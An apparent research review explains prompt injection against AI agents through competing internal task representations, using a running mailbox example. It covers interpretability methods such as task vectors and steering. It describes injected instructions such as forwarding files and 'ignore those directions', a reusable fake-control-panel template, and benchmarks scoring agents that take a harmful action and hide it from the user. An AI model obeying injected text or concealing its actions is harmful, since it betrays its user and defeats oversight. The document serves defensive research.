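# Prompt injection as competition between internal task representations

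## Prompt injection and the task-competition explanation

Prompt injection is an attack in which a large language model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models with tools to read mail, browse the web, edit files and send messages on a person's behalf. Strangers write much of what these agents read. Security researchers have described how the attack looks from outside the model since 2022, but how it works inside the model is still an open question. One explanation is that the model keeps an internal state encoding its current task, that the injected instruction creates a second such state, and that the attack succeeds when the second state determines the output instead of the first.

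Suppose a user asks an agent with access to their mailbox and files to summarise the latest email from a supplier. The agent's mail tool returns a message about delivery dates, which also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the contract files to an outside address. The user's request is the trusted task and the hidden instruction is the injected task. The whole email is untrusted text, so the agent should use it as information but not follow instructions in it. Forwarding the files would be a breach, but summarising the email would not, even if the summary mentioned the hidden instruction.

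This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model. The instruction arrives in material the agent fetches while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, as when a user of the same mail assistant orders it to ignore the developer's rules and print its confidential setup text.

### From a translation prank to hijacked agents

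Direct prompt injection came first. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, which it must not follow, but GPT-3 gave the same answer. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by inserting a user's input into a string, and the attacker supplies input that is itself a command. Parameterised queries guard against this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison wanted the same for language models, but by April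 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. They argued that feeding retrieved material to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, and that processing a retrieved prompt can amount to running somebody else's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on applications they built themselves. Email was one delivery route, and they noted that an assistant able to read and send mail could spread an injection between mailboxes like a worm. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite a later demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which one malicious email was enough to leak internal data to the attacker, with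 no click from the user.

### How vulnerable agents are now

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. One of the 41 scenarios is close to the mailbox example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark a critical deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%.

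Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do, because the attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. But in most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. The agents therefore followed the injected instruction at roughly two to four times the headline rates.

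Those models date from 2025, and some newer ones resist better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a later Gray Swan benchmark, which measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. That chance was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen for Opus 5, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. These rates aren't directly comparable with the competition's because the attacks and scoring differ. Persistent attackers can still succeed against Opus 5. When an adaptive attacker got 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, only 0.56% of attempts worked with extended thinking on, but at least one attempt worked in 13 of the scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, 0.18% of attempts worked, in 4 scenarios.

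The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the competition's successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other competition model, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A single template, which frames the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. The researchers take this as a sign that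 different models share weaknesses, probably because of how developers train them to follow instructions. These results make a common internal mechanism worth looking for, but they do not identify it, because many mechanisms could produce the same success rates.

### What researchers can see and change inside a model

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, this sequence mixes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. Special marker tokens divide it into roles, which label the source of each stretch of text as system, user, model reasoning, assistant or tool. Developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from more trusted roles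 override those from less trusted ones. In the mailbox case, the user's request sits between user markers and the email between tool markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes them with the same machinery as the text around them, so there is no counterpart to the parameterised query.

That machinery is the transformer, a stack of layers that work on one vector per token position. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If *h* is the vector going into a layer, the vector coming out is

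*h*′ = *h* + (what the attention heads add) + (what the feed-forward part adds).

Because layers add to this vector, one position can carry several pieces of information at once along different directions. The vector just before the agent acts could hold one component for "summarise" and another for "forward". The architecture does not force the model to settle on one of them early.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, weighted by learned relevance. In a standard transformer, the weights of one head at one position add up to 1, so more weight on the email leaves less for other tokens, possibly including the user's request. But a layer has many heads, so one can attend to the email while another attends to the user's request.

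Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs, and researchers study them mainly with three methods. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the model has just read an injected instruction. The probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of *h* and converts it into a score. An accurate probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but researchers have to intervene on them to test whether the model uses it.

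In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run with those from another. They might run the mailbox agent on the supplier's email once with the hidden line and once without it, then copy the clean run's activations at one layer and position into the attacked run. If the agent stops forwarding the files, those activations played a causal part in the breach. Steering is cruder but more practical, because it needs only a vector *v* and not a matching clean run, which no deployed agent has. The researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and observes how behaviour changes as α grows.

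The attack success rate, a common measure in this research, is the share of attempted injections that end in a breach, though studies add their own conditions, such as the concealment rule. The rate doesn't show whether successes are concentrated in particular scenarios. If every attempt on GPT 5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure is 20%, which suggests that some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

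AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC can look more impressive than it is. Kale and Vishwanath ran the usual test for injection probes with only seven numbers, which described position in the conversation and the length of the texts. They reached 0.91 to 0.98 without looking at the model.

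Their material came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that many of these studies use. It simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace with email and files, the messaging service Slack, and travel booking. Each has its own tools, a set of user tasks such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker tasks such as sending money to a given account. A run pairs one user task with one attacker task and plants the attacker task somewhere in the application's data, often inside one of several stock templates. Some templates just put "TODO:" in front of the attacker's request, while others wrap it in a formatted block presented as coming from the user. With the formatted block, the six open models that Kale and Vishwanath tested carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs. The pairing is useful for studying competing tasks because a researcher knows both tasks in advance and can change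 one while holding the other fixed, or remove the injection and rerun the user task.

### Five premises and a corollary

The task-competition explanation is hard to test when stated loosely, because "the attacker's instruction won" can describe any successful attack. Dividing it into five separate claims makes it testable.

1. *The model forms an internal state that encodes the task and drives the output.* In the mailbox case something in the activations stands for "summarise this email", and changing it changes what the agent does. A probe that reads the task from the activations would establish only the encoding. The driving takes an intervention to show.

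2. *Two such states in one context compete.* Strengthening the state for "forward the files" should loosen the grip of "summarise" on what the agent does next. The contest cannot be over the whole run, because an agent can do both: in the competition described above, successful attacks typically ended with the agent taking the harmful action and still giving the user an ordinary-looking answer. If there is a contest, it is over each action.

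3. *An injected instruction enters that competition.* This is less obvious than it sounds. A model could take in the hidden line purely as a fact about the email, namely that it contains a request to forward files. It would then have something more to report and no second task. The premise is that the line produces a state of the same kind as the user's own request does.

4. *The model represents the source of text too weakly to favour the trusted task reliably.* Some information about source may well get through, and the better models do resist most attempts. The claim is that it does not tip the balance dependably, so that a well-written injection can outweigh it.

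5. *The outcome of the competition decides whether the attack succeeds.* The relative strength of the two states just before the agent acts should predict a breach, and reversing it should reverse the result.

If all five premises hold, changing these states would be a defence. A developer could strengthen the trusted task's state or weaken the injected one while the model runs, without having to recognise the attacker's wording. In practice, this requires more than the five premises. The developer has to find the injected state without knowing the attack beforehand. The intervention also has to preserve instructions in documents that users do want carried out, as when someone asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email. Even if adding a large vector to the activations stops the forwarding, it may do so only by making the agent worse at everything.

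### Rival accounts, and what would count against this one

Three other accounts cover much of the same ground.

- Misperceived speaker: the model takes the injected text for the words of someone it should obey, because, as Ye and colleagues argue, it infers who is speaking from how a text sounds more than from the markers around it.
- Captured attention: the injected instruction draws the attention of certain heads away from the user's instruction, and the output follows whatever those heads copy.
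- Memorised wording: models that resist injections have mostly learned to recognise familiar attack phrases, so an attack succeeds when its phrasing is new to them.

The memorised-wording account is mainly about why defences fail, and it has some recent support. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

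None of the three accounts strictly excludes task competition. A shift of attention might be how one task state strengthens relative to another, and a misperceived speaker might be why the model's information about source fails to protect the user. The misperceived-speaker account becomes a real alternative if the misperception is enough by itself to cause a breach. A model that takes the hidden line for a new message from the user has no conflict to settle, because it believes the user has changed their mind and now wants the files forwarded. An experiment could separate the two accounts by rewriting the injection to sound less like a user and measuring whether the state for "forward the files" weakens relative to the state for "summarise". If breaches stop while the relative strength of the two states stays the same, the cause is perceived source rather than the balance of tasks.

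The strongest evidence against task competition would come from intervening on the states. Suppose researchers locate the state for "forward the files" and weaken it until the state for "summarise" clearly dominates, but the agent still forwards the files as often as before. That would mean the relative strength of the two states does not determine which task the agent performs, unless the researchers had found the wrong state. To rule that out, they would first have to show that the same intervention changes behaviour on an ordinary prompt where the user asks the agent to forward the files.

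Failed attacks also help test the competition explanation. If a model resists an injection without ever forming a representation of the injected task, something stopped the attack before the two tasks could compete. Competition could then explain, at most, the attacks that succeed.

A simpler test varies the trusted input and needs no access to the activations. An experimenter can keep the email fixed and make the user's request more explicit or more vague. If the two tasks compete, the breach rate should change. If it stays flat across many such changes, the injected instruction succeeds or fails on its own, without competing with the user's task. The warning Goodside added to a prompt in 2022 had no effect, which is weak evidence against competition, but this was a single prompt on a model that is now very old.

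## How a language model represents the task it is performing

According to premise 1, a model forms an internal state that encodes its task and drives its output. Most of the evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any training. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model answers "Yellow", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Information about the rule has to travel from the examples to the final arrow, where the model produces its answer. It could arrive as one compact state, or the model could compare corn with each earlier item without forming such a state. Researchers can distinguish these two possibilities by intervening on the model's activations.

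### What counts as a task representation

In this research, a task *t* is a mapping from queries to answers, such as country to capital or word to opposite. A task representation is an internal state that encodes which task to perform and causally affects the output. Researchers usually test for one by taking the state from a prompt that specifies *t*, inserting it into a prompt that contains only a new query *x*′, and checking whether the model answers *t*(*x*′).

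The new query helps distinguish the task from the answer, because a state that held only "Cairo" would produce Cairo for Norway too. It also helps separate the task from the topic, because a state that held only "countries and cities" would make city names more likely without favouring Oslo. Pairs of tasks with the same inputs, such as producing a verb's past tense or its "-ing" form, are a stricter test of this. It is harder to rule out the effect of wording. A state might record the layout of its original prompt and still work when transplanted into a similar one, so researchers have to move the state between prompts that express the same task differently.

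In the mailbox case, a representation of "summarise" should make the agent summarise a different email too, whereas a state that stored the delivery dates or the phrase "latest email" would not.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a prompt of examples in two stages. The early layers compress the examples *S* into a vector θ at the final arrow, and the later layers apply it to the query *x*:

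output = *f*(*x*; θ(*S*)).

To test this, they had to keep θ from depending on the query and keep the later layers from attending to the examples. They ran the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the state at the arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the saved state, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

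The vectors also behaved as task representations should. Fifty vectors for the same task, each made from different examples and a different dummy query, were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks. Projecting the French-to-English vector onto the model's vocabulary gave "English" as one of the top words, though the word had never appeared in the prompt.

Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt and transplanted the vector for another. With past-tense examples in the prompt and the "-ing" vector at the arrow, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter examples and an uppercase vector, it gave the capital letter 77% of the time. The transplant overwrote the arrow's state at that layer, including whatever the examples had put there, so these results show that the later layers depend much more on that state than on information taken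 directly from the examples. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two task states are present together.

### Deriving a function vector for capitals

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently developed a similar idea in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* and traced the task representation to particular attention heads. The country-to-capital task illustrates the four steps of their method.

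1. *Average.* The prompts have the form "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, …, Egypt:". For each head *k*, take its output *a*ₖ(*p*ᵢ) at the last token of prompt *p*ᵢ, and average it over *n* prompts that the model answers correctly:

   *ā*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ₖ(*p*ᵢ).

   The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so whatever is specific to Egypt or Cairo mostly averages out.

2. *Score.* Shuffle the capitals, so that France goes with Tokyo and Japan with Santiago. Run the model on this shuffled prompt *p̃*, run it again with head *k*'s output set to its average, and record how much likelier the right answer becomes:

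   CIE(*k*) = *P*(Cairo | *p̃*, with *a*ₖ set to *ā*ₖ) − *P*(Cairo | *p̃*).

This is the head's causal indirect effect. The shuffled prompt already contains countries, capitals and the layout, but it lacks the rule that pairs each country with its capital, so signalling geography alone adds little to a head's effect. Averaging each head's effect over many prompts and tasks gives a ranking of all the heads.

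3. *Sum.* Add up the averages of the top-ranked heads, the set *A*, to get the function vector:

   *v* = Σ *ā*ₖ, for *k* in *A*.

The researchers used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model. They used the same ten for every task, and only the heads' average outputs change from task to task.

4. *Add.* Put *v* into the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers: *h*′ = *h* + *v*. In GPT-J this is layer 9 of 28.

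With this vector, GPT-J named the right capital for 83% of country names given without examples. The unmodified model continued the opening "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, while the model with the vector wrote about Amsterdam. Average accuracy across six tasks on queries without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

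The averaged vector still carries some information about the answers. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capitals vector directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test whether only these words mattered, they built substitute vectors that decoded to nearly the same words. The better of the two substitutes for capitals reached 58% accuracy, against 83% for the real vector. For opposites, a substitute that matched the top 100 words reached 5%, against 48%. The vector therefore contains more than a list of likely answers. Adding it in late layers also had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers above it rather than promoting answer words directly.

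On 20 other prompt layouts, the vectors still raised GPT-J's average accuracy on bare queries from 6% to 40%, though this was less than on the original layout. The vector for opposites worked even when the prompt called for a synonym. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym in 53% of cases with the vector and 2% without it.

### Detecting the task and carrying it out

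A function vector is a sum of many components, which Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one meaning per feature. Ordinary decompositions included many irrelevant features, so the researchers optimised the features' weights to keep the vector's effect with as few features as possible. This cut the number of active features by 50% to 80%.

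Researchers found two families of features in Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model. Task-execution features are active just before the model performs the task, and about 90% of their activity in example prompts falls on the arrows before the answers. For instance, a feature for opposites is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Task-detection features are active on the completed answers, which account for 97% of their activity. When the researchers removed the detection features, the matching execution features weakened, but the link was unusually weak for two tasks. Most execution features improved only one task or a group of related ones, such as translations.

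This makes premise 1 more specific. The model represents evidence of a task at one place and forms the state it uses to perform the task at another. That state may be brief. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the colons where an answer is due. It also reports that function vectors did not work at all on bare queries in Gemma 3, so the method doesn't carry over to every model.

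### Instructions instead of examples

Injections are usually instructions, such as "forward the contract files", rather than sets of examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted Todd's method from examples to instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each of about 50 tasks, they had a large Llama model infer the task from examples and write instructions for it, then kept the five instructions that worked best.

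Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so the scoring step needed a different uninformative prompt. The researchers replaced each instruction with three kinds of text of similar length and probability under the model: strings of sampled tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They averaged the results. They then took the top 20 heads and added the resulting vector a third of the way through the layers, as before.

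The instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They were much more effective in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, which have learned only to predict text. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version after each training stage, the vectors improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences, but changed little after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Vectors from instruction-trained models also steered several of the corresponding base models, which suggests that the base models can already use the internal states these vectors produce but do not reliably form them from an instruction.

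However, the heads were mostly different. The top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion ones. These overlaps are still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 among the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. The instruction heads also had smaller causal effects, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that models spread the processing of instructions over more components.

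Different heads could in principle deliver the same representation, and rankings of heads depend on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual average, and in one comparison this selected only 2 of the 10 heads that Todd's method selects. But Davidson and colleagues had other evidence of a difference between instructions and demonstrations. Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, though part of that gain came from the larger size of the combined addition, since in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well. They also took heads chosen with one kind of prompt and used those heads' average outputs from the other kind. Accuracy fell in every case, but mostly fell less when the heads came from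 instructions and the outputs from demonstrations. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms, but their method can't rule out a common representation.

For prompt injection, the positive result matters more than the split between examples and instructions, because the user's request and the injected text are normally both instructions and could plausibly use the same machinery. The split mainly matters for detection methods. A defender who builds a "forward the files" vector from examples and then looks for it in an agent may miss the state that an instruction creates. Davidson and colleagues expect the same difficulty with disguised or adversarially presented tasks.

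### The same task in another format

A function vector can depend strongly on the form of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In all four models, vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the vectors clustered by format and not by relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format (1 means the same direction).

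The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They summed these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. The top 20 heads by this criterion and the 20 with the strongest causal effects overlapped by at most four heads in any model, and by none in the largest Llama model.

To compare the vectors, they gave the model ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. For the query "salty", the unmodified model favoured a French answer and gave the opposite, "sweet", a probability of 2%. The table shows which token each vector for opposites raised most.

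| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of French "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded both the relation and the form of the answer, including the opening bracket of a multiple-choice reply. The concept vectors encoded the relation with less information about the answer's form, but they had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present.

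This complicates premise 1, because the state that encodes the task most abstractly in these models is largely separate from the one that drives the output. A detector built on the first state could recognise a task across many phrasings and still be of little use for predicting what the model will do. A defence that steers the model with the second state might have to match the format in which the task arrived. However, patching between formats repeatedly identified the same causal heads, so a defender would know which heads to examine.

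### What a single vector cannot hold

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an injected task vector works like one extra example, blended from the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the rule that the model can infer from one example is a rank-one matrix, *W* = *uv*ᵀ, whose output is always a multiple of the vector *u*.

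That rules out most two-way mappings. Suppose *W* must turn *x* into *y* and *y* into *x*, as in a task that switches the case of a letter. Both vectors are then outputs of *W*, so both are multiples of *u*, and *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice to *x* returns *x*, so *c*² = 1 and *y* can only be *x* or −*x*. A rank-one rule therefore cannot swap two vectors that lie along different lines.

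Real models aren't linear, so the researchers tested the prediction on Llama 7B. With a task vector, the model turned lower-case letters into capitals with 91% accuracy and capitals into lower case with 99%. Accuracy on the combined task fell to 55%, near chance, though the model scored 100% when given examples in the prompt. The model also did much worse with vectors than with examples on combined translation and grammar tasks. The two clear exceptions were copying and opposites, which fit the cases *y* = *x* and *y* = −*x*. Accuracy on combined tasks improved when the researchers injected a vector at every arrow of a prompt with several examples.

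The weakness may come partly from how researchers extract the vectors. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a vector directly, adjusting it until the model gave the right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors beat extracted ones at every layer and, when added early, matched or beat the examples themselves. They also worked at other token positions. These results show that an added state can make the model perform a task, but not that the model forms that state itself when it reads a prompt, as premise 1 requires.

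Switching a letter's case is about the simplest conditional task: make it uppercase if it is lowercase, and lowercase if it is uppercase. Requests to agents often have conditions too, as when a user wants a summary unless the supplier has changed the price. If a single vector fails even for switching case, the model probably represents such a request across several vectors or positions.

### Heads that matter but do not transfer a task

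An attention head can pass several tests for encoding a task without carrying a representation that transfers to other prompts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He checked whether removing a head damaged the behaviour, whether a probe could read the task from the head, and whether restoring its output repaired the damage. He then transplanted the output into a prompt that asked for a different operation, to test whether the task transferred.

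Quirke tested whether attention heads carry the operation a prompt asks for by moving their outputs from one prompt to another. None of the heads or groups of heads he tested this way transferred an operation cleanly. One head in Qwen 2.5 had seemed to carry the operation in clock-time problems. Removing it together with four others hurt performance on these problems far more than on any other kind, and restoring its normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Moving its output from an addition problem to a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control transplant between prompts that asked for the same operation raised it by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general.

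Quirke leaves open whether portable task states exist. His full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and only attention heads he had selected. To check the method, he added a known kind of function vector to Qwen. The vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify which comparison to perform, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

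That last result seems to conflict with the antonyms that GPT-J produced after "a synonym for", and with Hendel's past-tense examples. One possible reason is that GPT-J had no training in following instructions, so the word "synonym" may have constrained it less than an explicit request constrains Qwen. Another is that Hendel and colleagues replaced the state at the arrow, whereas Quirke added to the existing state. An injected instruction is closer to Quirke's case, because it arrives in a context that already contains an explicit request from the user.

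### From one-word answers to an agent's task

For one-step tasks, premise 1 is well supported. Several groups, using different models and extraction methods, have moved the state from one prompt to another and seen the model perform the task on new inputs. Instructions also produce such states, though less compact ones than examples do. However, the evidence is against a single state with a fixed form, which the phrase "the current task" suggests. The state varies with the format of the prompt, and different kinds of prompt use partly different attention heads. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls the question of which activations count as task vectors "still somewhat controversial".

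Extending these methods to an agent also raises practical problems. The causal indirect effect measures the probability of one correct answer, but an email has many good summaries. A researcher can more easily measure the agent's choice of tool by comparing, just before it acts, the probability of the first token of a forwarding call with that of the first token of a summary. Function vectors also average over many prompts, whereas an attack may appear only once. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a function vector from a single prompt, which would suit an agent better, although finding the right heads still requires many prompts first.

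Timing may matter even more. If task states form mainly where an answer is due, an agent could rebuild its representation of the task at each step from the text in its context, rather than keep a state representing "summarise" from the first tool call to the last. The agent could then perform the injected task at one step and return to the user's at the next.

The one-word results therefore justify looking for a state that favours one action over another when the agent chooses, but not assuming that such a state lasts through a run. To establish premise 1 for the mailbox agent, a researcher would have to take the state from a run in which the user really asks for files to be forwarded, and add it just before the tool choice in a run about a different email, where the user asks for a summary. The agent would then have to forward files while the request for a summary is still in its context.

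## What it means for two task representations to compete

According to premise 2, two task states in one context compete. Researchers use the word "competition" for at least three different processes, which leave different traces in the activations. A defence that works against one process may fail against another.

### Mixture, dilution and suppression

In a *mixture*, both tasks keep some probability. Just before the mailbox agent acts, the model might give the summary 70% and the forwarding call 30%, and which one it produces is down to chance. In *dilution*, one task's signal weakens the other's. The state for "summarise" is fainter when the email contains the hidden line than when it doesn't, perhaps because the hidden line has drawn attention away from the user's request. In *suppression*, some component responds to one task by pushing down the other, so a state present in the middle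 layers is gone by the later ones.

Breach rates can't distinguish these processes, so a researcher would have to measure how strong the trusted task's state is at each layer, with and without the injection, and then intervene.

| Process | Trusted task's state once the injection is present | Intervention that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | As strong as before | Removing the injected state changes the output but not the trusted state |
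| Dilution | Weaker from the layer where it forms | Blocking attention to the injected text restores the trusted state |
| Suppression | Normal at first, then falls in later layers | Disabling the suppressing component restores the trusted state, with the injected state still there |

The processes can also occur together. If two tasks share a fixed total, such as total attention weight, each dilutes the other's signal inside the model, and the output can still be a mixture of the two. The distinction matters for defence because boosting the trusted state should help against dilution, but a component in a later layer that suppresses that state could undo the boost.

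### Several tasks at once

The best evidence for mixtures comes from *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024). They filled prompts with examples of several tasks in random order, 20 for each task, and recorded the probability of each task's answer to a final query. One prompt mixed sums answered in digits with sums answered in English, French and Spanish words. For "91 + 83 →", Llama 3 70B put 98% of its probability on the four correct answers, in shares of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. GPT-3.5 and Qwen 1.5 72B also split their probability between at least two tasks in each of the four sets of tasks. The shares didn't always match the proportions of examples. Given equal numbers of examples for a country's capital, its continent and its name in capital letters, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital.

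Models can split probability between two tasks without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to copy one character from an eight-character string, and each training prompt used the same position throughout. When half the examples in a test prompt copied the second character and half copied the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

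The researchers also looked at task vectors in Llama 3 8B. Vectors from mixed prompts fell between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the examples, at least when viewed along two axes chosen to separate the tasks as well as possible. To test whether such an intermediate state produces mixed answers, they blended two task vectors,

*V* = λ*V*₁ + (1 − λ)*V*₂,

and patched the blend into prompts that contained only a query. The model gave probability to both answers, and the shares moved with λ. But the blend put more probability on irrelevant answers than real mixed prompts did, and the answers' probabilities followed λ less linearly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending is enough to produce mixed outputs but does not fully explain how models handle several tasks.

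This is competition only in a weak sense. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others, even if the two internal states never affect each other. The tasks in these prompts also had equal status, since nothing marked one as the user's and the other as a stranger's.

### A smooth blend that looks like a switch

Attacks usually look all-or-nothing, because the agent either forwards the files or doesn't. A smooth blend of the two task states can also produce this behaviour, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that one state has suppressed the other. The following numbers are hypothetical.

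Suppose λ is the trusted task's share of the blend just before the model acts. A pure trusted state gives the trusted answer log-odds of 8 over the injected one, a pure injected state gives −8, and the later layers respond in proportion to the shares. Then

log-odds = 8λ − 8(1 − λ) = 8(2λ − 1).

With λ = 0.6, the log-odds are 1.6, and the trusted answer has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−1.6), or 83%. With λ = 0.4, its probability is 17%. Moving a fifth of the blend from one task to the other therefore raises the chance of a breach from 17% to 83%, even though each state has changed only a little and neither has removed the other. If the model always picks the most likely answer, a shift in λ from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to switch its output from the trusted answer to the injected one.

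Real models show curves of this shape. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B follows an S-curve as examples accumulate in the prompt, and that steering the activations shifts the curve. A researcher who suspects suppression should therefore plot the log-odds instead of the breach rate. In the toy example, the log-odds form a straight line as λ changes, so a sudden jump would suggest a mechanism other than smooth blending.

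Generating an answer one token at a time makes the outcome look even more one-sided. Xiong and colleagues observed that after the first token, models tend to continue with only one of the tasks, which they call generation collapse. Once an agent has written the opening of a forwarding call, having that opening in its context makes the rest of the call more likely. A complete and confident breach could therefore start from a single token at which the two tasks were almost equally likely.

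### When one signal weakens another

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* examines how separate examples combine to form a function vector. The researchers blocked attention so that the last position could attend to only one example and the query, then extracted a vector for that example alone. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma 2 2B. Adding this sum to a query without examples recovered most of the full-prompt vector's effect.

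The weights depend on how much each example reveals. In one set of prompts, about two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous because they fit more than one rule, such as changing a word's form and copying it. The heads that build the function vector attended more to the clear examples. On a past-tense task with ten examples, the clear ones received 32% of the attention given to examples when information could not pass between them, and 61% when it could.

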